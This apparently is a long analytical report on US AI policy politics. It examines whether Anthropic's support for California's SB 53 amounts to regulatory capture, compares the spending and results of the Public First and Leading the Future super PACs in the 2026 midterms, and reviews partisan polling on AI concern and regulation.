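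Amodei had wanted government guardrails, but he signed something closer to a promise by companies to "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His signature shows that he will cooperate with Trump when the terms are light, but it is weak evidence of his politics, because Musk and Brockman signed too.

"Democratic-leaning" is a fair description of Anthropic's donations, and the California gift makes it harder for the company to dispute that. But the description doesn't predict its policies well. Anthropic praised Trump's AI plan and put its model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which a company that simply followed the Democratic Party would not have done.

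### What capture would look like

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. An industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need, and it may want a subsidy or limits on new competitors in return.

Critics of Anthropic can use Stigler's theory to test whether the company is seeking regulatory capture. If it is, the rules it supports should cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic and make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. The company should also have influence over whoever writes or enforces those rules.

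California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, is the best test of whether the company is seeking regulatory capture, because the bill is now law. It requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer's duties depend on the computing power it used to train a model and its revenue in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

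| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Has not trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Has trained such a model, with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers, avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk |
| Has trained such a model, with revenue above $500 million | All of the above, and also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from models used internally |

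In his October statement, Amodei described SB 53 as exempting every company with revenue below $500 million. That overstates the exemption, because a smaller company that crosses the computing threshold still has the lighter duties, though most start-ups use far less computing power than that. The definition also covers only developers that used that much computing power themselves, so a start-up that adapts another company's large model appears to have no duties.

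### Does SB 53 cost rivals more?

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what compliance costs. If it took ten employees at $400,000 each, it would cost $4 million a year. That would be 0.8 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for the full duties, and 0.06 percent for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $7 billion in October 2025. The smaller company's share would be about 14 times larger, which fits the theory, but it would still be small.

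Anthropic's added cost was probably smaller still. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements would formalise practices it and many other leading developers already followed. It was also the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). A large competitor that had disclosed less would have more work to do. SB 53 may therefore give Anthropic a modest advantage, but mainly over other large companies, not the start-ups Sacks says he wants to protect.

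Anthropic openly argued that without a law, companies would be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete, and that SB 53 would create "a level playing field". A company could make this argument because it wanted to burden its rivals or because it feared being undercut for behaving responsibly.

### Influence over the rules and barriers to entry

Anthropic had some influence over the bill. Amodei said the company supported the revenue exemption and had proposed an early version of it. Stigler's theory predicts this kind of influence, but Anthropic used it to exempt smaller competitors.

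The law also gives developers a lot of control over their own obligations. They write their own safety frameworks, which must address "industry-consensus best practices" that the leading companies help to define. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks the law. Anthropic gave $900,000 to the party that runs the state. That gift deserves scrutiny on Stigler's account, although there is no evidence that it bought lenient treatment.

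The charge that SB 53 is regulatory capture is weakest on barriers to entry. A company does not need a licence or the state's approval to release a model. Training a model above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a much bigger obstacle than the paperwork. As an illustration, if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, that training takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. A company that can spend that much is unlikely to be deterred by a few million dollars of compliance work.

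Lawmakers also removed one of the more expensive requirements. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final law includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could make it easier for newcomers to train models if the state funds it.

Anthropic's response to SB 1047, the earlier California bill, is some evidence against the claim that it seeks regulatory capture. That bill was more prescriptive, so a company that wanted to keep out competitors should have preferred it. But Amodei had "mixed feelings" because he thought its detailed tests would soon become outdated. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes him as saying he didn't want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling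 competition". A cynic could reply that SB 1047 would have burdened Anthropic too.

### Federal rules

Anthropic says it prefers a single national disclosure standard to differing state laws. Jack Clark has argued for simple federal rules with thresholds that protect start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Such a standard would have roughly the same effects as SB 53, and companies would follow only one set of rules.

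Export controls on chips fit the capture theory better. They deny computing power to Chinese developers, some of which compete with Anthropic, and they reduce Nvidia's sales. But Anthropic also refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, and loses revenue as a result. Many national security hawks who have no financial stake in an AI company also want the same controls.

Requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model would be a more serious barrier. A large company could keep selling its older models while it waited, but a start-up might have nothing else to sell. Sacks says that Anthropic wants this requirement. In endorsing SB 53 and commenting on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked for disclosure and testing, which can be required without a licence. In September, Sacks accused AI companies of wanting to slow down together. That would be stronger evidence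 if he could prove it, because cartels also agree to limit output.

Anthropic has shown no sign of controlling the federal regulator. In May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The next month the government used export controls to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting this kind of permission system, but it was one of the first companies to suffer from one.

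The accord might offer a better route to influence. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop industry standards, which governments could later turn into law. Stigler would have recognised the danger of letting a few leading companies draft rules that later entrants must follow. But Trump's White House created the accord, and Anthropic's competitors have as much say in it as Anthropic does.

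### What the other developers did

Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. If the bill protected established AI companies in general, the others should have welcomed it too. Two technology trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. OpenAI said only after the law had passed that it could "live with it", and Meta called it a step in the right direction.

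This is good evidence that the industry as a whole did not acquire the law, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for Anthropic alone. Other companies may also have disliked the precedent more than the law itself, because they could expect other states to copy the law.

Anthropic does not look unusually powerful as a lobbyist either. It spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple its first-quarter spending, but OpenAI spent more in 2024 than Anthropic did in the first half of 2025. Gizmodo found little evidence for Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state AI laws.

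### Capture without bad intentions

Sacks made a better version of his argument on the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, one that does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere. He allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but said that "regardless", its proposals were a form of capture because they would help big companies and create "moats" that new entrants could not cross.

The charge of regulatory capture has some merit. Anthropic called the 10²⁶ compute threshold only "an acceptable starting point" and wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold, and a disclosure law that is cheap to comply with could become expensive. A company with a large policy staff would cope best, and officials might come to rely on its expertise, even if nobody planned it.

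But if a law counts as capture whenever it helps big companies, then nearly every safety law does, because fixed costs always weigh more on small firms. Whether a rule is worth its effect on competition depends on how much harm it prevents, which Sacks's definition leaves out. He still has to show that the moat exists, and SB 53 is a poor example of one, though a federal licence would be a good one.

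Amodei mainly replied that harming start-ups "makes no sense" for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers. That is true of start-ups that build products with Claude, but not of those that train competing models, which are the ones regulatory capture would keep out. Clark gave a better reply. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that modest rules now could prevent a harsh reaction later, as happened with nuclear power.

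OpenAI employees' donations provide some independent evidence that support for stricter AI regulation comes from sincere belief. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that these donations have tended to align with Anthropic's side, even though OpenAI's president helps fund the campaign against strict regulation. Many of the largest OpenAI donors in Transformer's data appear to work on AI safety. They gain nothing when a competitor does well, so concern about AI explains their donations better than commercial interest does.

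### Evidence that could separate belief from advantage

Amodei can believe that AI is dangerous and still run a company that profits from rules about it. Concern about safety and the desire for profit would often lead Anthropic to support the same policies, so only its choices in cases where the two conflict help show which motive is stronger.

California will soon provide a test of the capture charge, because from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. If Anthropic asks the state to extend the full duties to small companies whose models are well behind the leading ones, that would support the charge. If it asks for tougher duties that apply only to the most capable models, including its own, commercial advantage would be a poor explanation. Its position on funding CalCompute would also be evidence, because public computing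 power would help its future competitors without weakening any safety rule.

Private documents, such as draft amendments and emails to legislators, would be better still, because they could show whether Anthropic asks for the same exemptions in private that it praises in public. Researchers could also count how many new companies train models above the threshold before and after such laws take effect, but so few companies can afford to train them that it may take years to learn anything this way.

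## What did the rival AI super PACs spend, and on whom?

Anthropic's largest known political gifts went to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates of both parties who favour stricter AI rules. Public First Action's rival, Leading the Future, also supports candidates of both parties, but wants light federal rules that override state laws. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to a count by the writer Molly White cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs have to report which candidates they support or oppose, so their spending is a more direct test of the charge of partisanship than a philanthropist's personal donations.

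### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and later announced a total of $140 million, including commitments. In filings up to March 2026, it reported raising $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). More than 99 percent of that came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who had doubled their gifts to $25 million each, and from Greg and Anna Brockman.

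The main committee passes its money to affiliates. Think Big supports Democrats, American Mission supports Republicans, and Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October 2026, supports candidates who favour data centres. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network also includes the nonprofit Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors.

The network's two strategists come from different parties. Zac Moffatt advised Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and Josh Vlasto is a former Democratic aide who also worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

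The super PAC's main donors are public, but some of its suppliers may be undisclosed. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleging that Think Big and American Mission used shell companies to hide how they spent their money.

### Public First

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) led by Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who also runs ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

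Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift, it said that neither could be used to influence the election of any candidate. This condition probably restricts election spending less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on elections.

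Anthropic had given a quarter of Public First Action's $80 million when the group announced that total, not the half that Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes to it. The announcement came three weeks before Anthropic's second gift, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had given only the first $20 million. If the second $20 million came on top of the $80 million, Anthropic's share rose to 40 percent.

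The donors behind the rest are harder to identify. Anthropic employees had given the network's super PACs about $3.2 million under their own names by October, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, nearly $1 million from Peter Lofgren and $500,000 from Shauna Kravec, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. But the network's two party arms had raised $29.2 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). About 80 percent of that came directly from the nonprofit Public First Action, so the original donors don't appear in the filings.

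So voters can learn more about who funds the campaign against strict regulation than about who funds the campaign for it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that secrecy is a bigger problem when a nonprofit passes money to super PACs than when it hosts events or runs polls. Secrecy also makes it hard for Public First to answer the partisan charge, because a Republican who suspects that Dustin Moskovitz paid for an advertisement cannot use the filings to confirm or rule that out.

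### Why the networks have party arms and often leave out AI

A Utah advertisement from Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while a Texas advertisement from the same network called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Koltai (2026) found both while analysing more than 300 online campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

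A single committee could hardly have run both. Republican primary voters would distrust praise from a group that also boasts of fighting their president, and Democrats would distrust praise from one that also boasts of supporting him. Citation Needed's *Networks* observes that having an arm for each party lets Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, work in both parties' primaries and still call itself nonpartisan. Public First uses the same arrangement. Stewart leads the arm that helps Republicans and Carson the one that helps Democrats, so each can speak to his own side.

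Leading the Future also copied Fairshake in not discussing the industry that paid for its advertisements. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, said such groups try to help the candidate's campaign "rather than talking about their own issue all the time". The super PAC's first advertisement for Gober called him a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was "promoting American technology investment", according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

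Public First did much the same for Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah. Its advertisement quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down", as the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports. The advertisement did not mention the bill she has introduced on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, though it would have been an obvious thing to include.

The Spokesman-Review reports that Public First planned to praise Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for supporting export controls on AI chips, and Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, for her work on children's online safety. Both issues already appealed to many Republicans. But most of the 175 or more advertisements that the Tech Oversight Project had collected by August did not discuss AI as a campaign issue (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

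The simplest explanation is that voters cared more about other things. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites that poll and quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and thinks much of the networks' spending is a message to politicians. In his view, Leading the Future is showing politicians that it will attack them if they write AI laws without the industry, and Public First is showing that it will defend those who do. The advertisements can serve that purpose even if only the candidates know they have anything to do with AI.

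### The New York primary

Alex Bores is a former Palantir employee and a New York state assemblyman. He co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary was likely to decide the election.

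Leading the Future soon attacked Bores. An early advertisement claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, after persuading lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future then supported the final law but kept opposing Bores, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. Since the network now supported the law, spending millions against him makes more sense as a warning to other legislators than as an attempt to defeat a bad law.

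Think Big eventually spent $8.2 million against Bores. Reports of the money spent for him range from $15 million, which covers only Public First's Democratic arm, to $19 million, which includes several independent super PACs as well.

| Group that supported Bores | Main backers | Spent for him |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency investor | Nearly $2 million |
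| Dream NYC | An Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee | More than $1.7 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Union members, AI safety researchers and progressives | $285,000 |

These add up to about $19 million. The amount for Larsen's group comes from Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and the amount for Dream NYC comes from a Los Angeles Times article on ArcaMax. Both articles appeared before the vote, so the final amounts may be slightly higher. A different "$15 million" figure, in WKAR's report on the eve of the primary, combines what the two networks had spent for and against Bores by then.

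Bores's defenders presented him as an expert. One advertisement said that as a computer engineer he "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote a law to hold big technology companies accountable. Bores himself talked about the other side's donors, and after he lost he blamed AI "oligarchs". Talking about the donors was sensible in a Democratic primary, since they included investors known for supporting Trump.

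But Bores's own support came largely from a group that Anthropic funds, and his main opponent, fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher, could use that against him too. Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. In his victory speech he spoke of "the two big AI companies who've taken such an unusual interest" in the seat, and told them he would take his cues from neither. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

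The attacks probably didn't decide the race. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, more than Think Big spent against Bores. The advertising also made Bores better known in a crowded field, and he finished a close second. His defeat kept one author of an AI law out of Congress, but Leading the Future got a congressman with views similar to his. Public First spent almost twice as much and couldn't claim to have elected a champion of regulation.

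The attacks also appear to have helped the industry's opponents raise money. Public First Action's organisers told Axios that their fundraising had surged because of a backlash against spending on such attacks. Fundraisers have an interest in saying so, but the group did exceed its original $50 million goal by $30 million.

### A Republican race in Florida

In Florida's 25th District, Public First's Defending Our Values PAC spent $857,000 to support one Republican, Scott Singer, and $740,000 to oppose another, Daniel Franzese. Singer won the nomination and faced the Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz in November. Think Big had spent more than $300,000 on Moskowitz in the primaries, and he kept his seat, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

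A voter who assumed that AI safety money goes to Democrats and industry money goes to Republicans would have been wrong about which network supported each of the two candidates.

### Spending by party

Public First's party arms spent $17.9 million supporting Democrats and $7 million supporting Republicans, but $15 million of the Democratic total supported Bores in New York. Excluding that $15 million, 71 percent of their supportive spending helped Republicans, so the Florida race was less unusual than the New York race makes it seem.

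| Network | For Democrats | Against Democrats | For Republicans | Against Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $10.3 million | $8.2 million | $18.8 million | $0 |
| Public First's party arms | $17.9 million | $0 | $7.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Public First's party arms, without Bores | $2.9 million | $0 | $7.0 million | $1.4 million |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed and run to late November 2026. The Public First rows are sums of the candidate totals in Transformer's data, which run to 1 December. The combined totals are nearly equal, at about $28 million for Democrats and $26 million for Republicans, but each network leaned towards a different party.

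Whether to count Bores is debatable. He was the candidate Public First cared about most, and most of its total spending helped Democrats. But Leading the Future picked that race by attacking him first. Public First's spending on the other candidates is probably a better guide to what it does when it chooses for itself, although it covers only a dozen people.

The table also leaves out money the party arms didn't spend directly. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California Democrat, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Adding that to the last row would raise the Democratic total to $5.9 million, still below the Republican total.

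In July the group announced plans to spend $15 million supporting a dozen Republican members of Congress. Its Republican arm reported spending less than $8 million over the whole election, including on attacks. The nonprofit may have spent the rest on issue advertising, which wouldn't appear in the arm's total, or it may have spent less than planned.

Public First claims the larger overall total, but Leading the Future reported spending more on particular candidates. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. The candidate spending that the networks reported to the election commission is lower, at about $26 million for Public First's party arms and $37 million for Leading the Future. The overall totals include money that voters cannot trace to a candidate,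 and the candidate figures leave out much of the nonprofits' work.

### The November results

According to NDTV Profit, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, which included two in undecided races. The win rate was 59 percent for the safety side and at least 85 percent for the industry side. Carson nevertheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

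A group can have a high win rate without changing any result. Suppose it backs 40 candidates in safe seats who each have a 97 percent chance of winning, and eight who each have an even chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 43 winners out of 48 (40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8). These probabilities are invented, but they produce a record very similar to Leading the Future's.

The network put most of its general-election money into safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, mostly in races where the outcome was in doubt, but $21.3 million of it went to the Bores contest alone.

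Some of the primary victories were also easy. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober in Texas. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that his race was never close, since he won more than half the vote and avoided a runoff.

Close races are better evidence, and the industry network did badly in them. Its most expensive November race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. American Mission's candidates in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

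None of this proves that the industry's money hurt the candidates it supported. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night. Most Republicans in close races whom either network backed lost. Singer lost with Public First's support, and Graham lost with Leading the Future's. A network's record in November therefore largely reflects how many vulnerable Republicans it had chosen, and is weak evidence of whether its policies appealed to voters.

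Public First's network spent $1.6 million on the primary of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and she narrowly beat a progressive challenger. This may be the clearest case in which the network's money could have made the difference, though nobody can know how she would have done without it. Its support for an incumbent against a progressive also shows that Public First is not simply an arm of the party's left.

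Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee his vote, either. McAdams was one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, yet he has called for "federal guardrails". In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First had also advertised for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to overriding state laws.

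Leading the Future may not need reliable allies, however. It mainly has to keep strict bills from passing. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out the Senate's 60-vote threshold after the election, and because of that threshold, a few senators willing to listen to the group could be enough. Public First has to get a law passed, which is harder and gives it a good reason to keep spending on Republicans.

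### Progressives and the industry's donors

Progressives attacked Leading the Future over its donors' ties to Trump, much as critics of AI safety point to Moskovitz's gifts to Democrats. In April 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026) called on five House Democrats, including Jimmy Gomez of California, to disavow the network's endorsement because "Trump's biggest backers in tech" were funding it. The advocacy group Demand Progress built a website to track the money. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* called the network's main backers "top MAGA donors", though it reported that the top three beneficiaries were then all Democrats.

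The description of the donors is broadly accurate. According to Miller and colleagues, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. But like the charge against Moskovitz, this description is weak evidence about the candidates, since a Democrat such as Moskowitz could accept Think Big's help without adopting Andreessen's politics.

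Two Democratic operatives founded the super PAC Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. It advertises support from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Its co-founder, Shaunna Thomas, said, "The people who build AI want guardrails." Readers who know that these donors worked for the companies on the other side have reason to take their support seriously, because it goes against their own interests.

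The group later spent more than $1 million against Gomez and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him. It also spent more than $1 million against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican who lost despite American Mission's support. Guardrails Alliance can persuade Democrats in a way that Public First, with its Republican arm, cannot. But Democratic operatives lead it and progressives help fund it, so a Republican critic can cite it as a much better example of a partisan AI safety group than Public First.

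Pressure on the industry's donors had some effect. In September Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. He had faced strong opposition from OpenAI employees after the Bores race, according to NDTV Profit. In mid-October Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic funder, also distanced himself from it and said he wouldn't give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

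Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election and says it will spend in the 2028 campaign. But Conway's departure leaves it with no named Democratic donor, which makes the label "Trump's backers" easier to apply.

### A Democratic cause or a fight between companies?

During the primaries, people who followed the spending mostly saw it as a fight between two companies. White, the researcher who tracks it, told Michigan Public that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Lasher's speech made the same point to a larger audience. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats donors on both sides as one small group, "Big AI", that has given more than $180 million to influence policy.

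That view hurts Public First with voters of both parties, because the suspicion is about interests more than party loyalty. It also leaves out an important difference: Public First wants rules that would bind Anthropic, while Leading the Future's donors mostly want fewer rules. But that difference won't reassure a voter who believes Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture.

By November a partisan divide was clearer, and it came mainly from the industry's side. Many Democrats won after campaigning against technology billionaires and data centres. Afterwards Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". If Republicans come to see AI regulation as a way for Democrats to target Republican donors, Moskovitz's donations will hardly matter.

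We can't conclude that the super PACs taught many voters this, because their advertisements rarely mentioned AI. Someone who saw the one for Maloy learned that Trump liked her, but nothing about AI safety. There seems to be no published survey on which party voters connect with either network. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to harm society more than help it, but that result doesn't show whom they blame or trust.

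Politicians and their staff, however, know who paid for the advertisements. Republicans in Congress can see that Public First spent heavily to support members of their party, and that several of them still lost close races. The next AI safety bill will need votes from some Republicans who have judged from those races how much Public First's support helps.

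## Have Republican and Democratic voters divided over AI safety?

By June 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were, for the first time in surveys going back to 2021. But a Republican can fear AI, want the government to test new models, trust Trump with the issue more than he trusts Democrats, and still vote based on petrol prices. Concern about AI, support for rules, trust in a party to handle AI, and how much AI affects people's votes should therefore be measured separately.

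### Concern about AI

Pew Research Center regularly asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It counts independents who lean towards a party with that party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found almost no difference between the parties in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found a seven-point gap a year later.

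| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Since 2023, concern has risen from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have shown no significant change. One would expect this pattern if people were following politicians, because committed partisans usually hear more of what their leaders say.

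Pew's question covers everything from chatbots to job losses, so it is a loose measure of concern about AI safety. The October 2026 poll reported by The Pulse of NH is a closer measure. It found that 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The parties were furthest apart on economic inequality, which was a Democratic theme long before anyone campaigned about AI. Among Democrats, 66 percent considered it a high risk, compared with 36 percent of Republicans.

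### Support for rules

Republicans and Democrats are much closer when pollsters ask what they want. On 15 and 16 September 2026, just after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, an online survey asked 1,007 likely voters what they prioritised most on AI. Eighty percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans chose safety, according to the results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026). Only 18 percent of Republicans chose innovation, but 42 percent of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, and 28 percent thought he put safety first.

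The sheet does not name the pollster. Almost anyone can favour "safety" when it is undefined and involves no trade-offs, so a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction would give the same answer.

Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, while 51 percent wanted a Democratic House and 39 percent a Republican one. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 10 of those 71 points came from people who wanted a Republican House, or about a quarter of that group. This minimum assumes that all other voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

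Answers to questions about a specific rule depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, asked about government tests of advanced models before release, describing them as checks on whether a model could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks (AIPI, 2026). National security is probably the justification most likely to appeal to Republicans, so the answers would be a poor guide to how they would react to a rule described as a federal licence.

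The side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The ballot questions carried no party labels. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican places among those that passed restrictions. He compares places rather than individual voters, and only covers towns and counties that had a measure on the ballot.

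In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centres in their own communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The gap between the parties was wide, but a majority of Republicans were still opposed. Support for restricting data centres also isn't the same as support for AI safety. When asked to explain their opposition, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13 percent mentioned a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

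The parties differed earlier over who should regulate. In March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats did, as Anderson and Bishop report. For the European Union, the figures were 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats. Republicans do not usually trust federal regulators more than Democrats do. The most likely explanation is that many respondents took "the United States" to mean the Trump administration. If so, Republican trust could fall under a Democratic president, and it would be a mistake to count those 54 percent as supporters of regulation.

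### Trust in a party to handle AI

Political scientists use the term issue ownership for the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Neither party clearly owned AI for most of 2026. Pollsters asked about it in at least four surveys:

- NBC News (2026) interviewed 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports the answers on AI.
- Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* covers 1,001 registered voters, interviewed from 17 to 20 April.
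- The New York Times and Siena published a poll on 15 September, which Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, summarises.
- Navigator, a progressive polling project, surveyed Americans from 1 to 5 October for Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

| Poll | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Democratic share of those who chose a party |
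|---|---|---|---|
| NBC, early March | 19% | 20% | 49% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 49% |
| Navigator, October | 32% | 23% | 58% |

The totals vary so much because some pollsters make it easier to choose neither party. In the NBC poll, 33 percent said neither party was doing a good job and 24 percent said the parties were about the same, while 97 percent of Fox's respondents picked a party. The last column, which removes that difference, shows an even split until September and then a Democratic lead.

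The nine-point lead Navigator found may partly reflect the wording of its question, which set Democrats against "Trump and Republicans". People who like their local Republican but not the president could answer differently if asked only about the parties. However, a Quinnipiac analyst also described independents as siding with Democrats on AI, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

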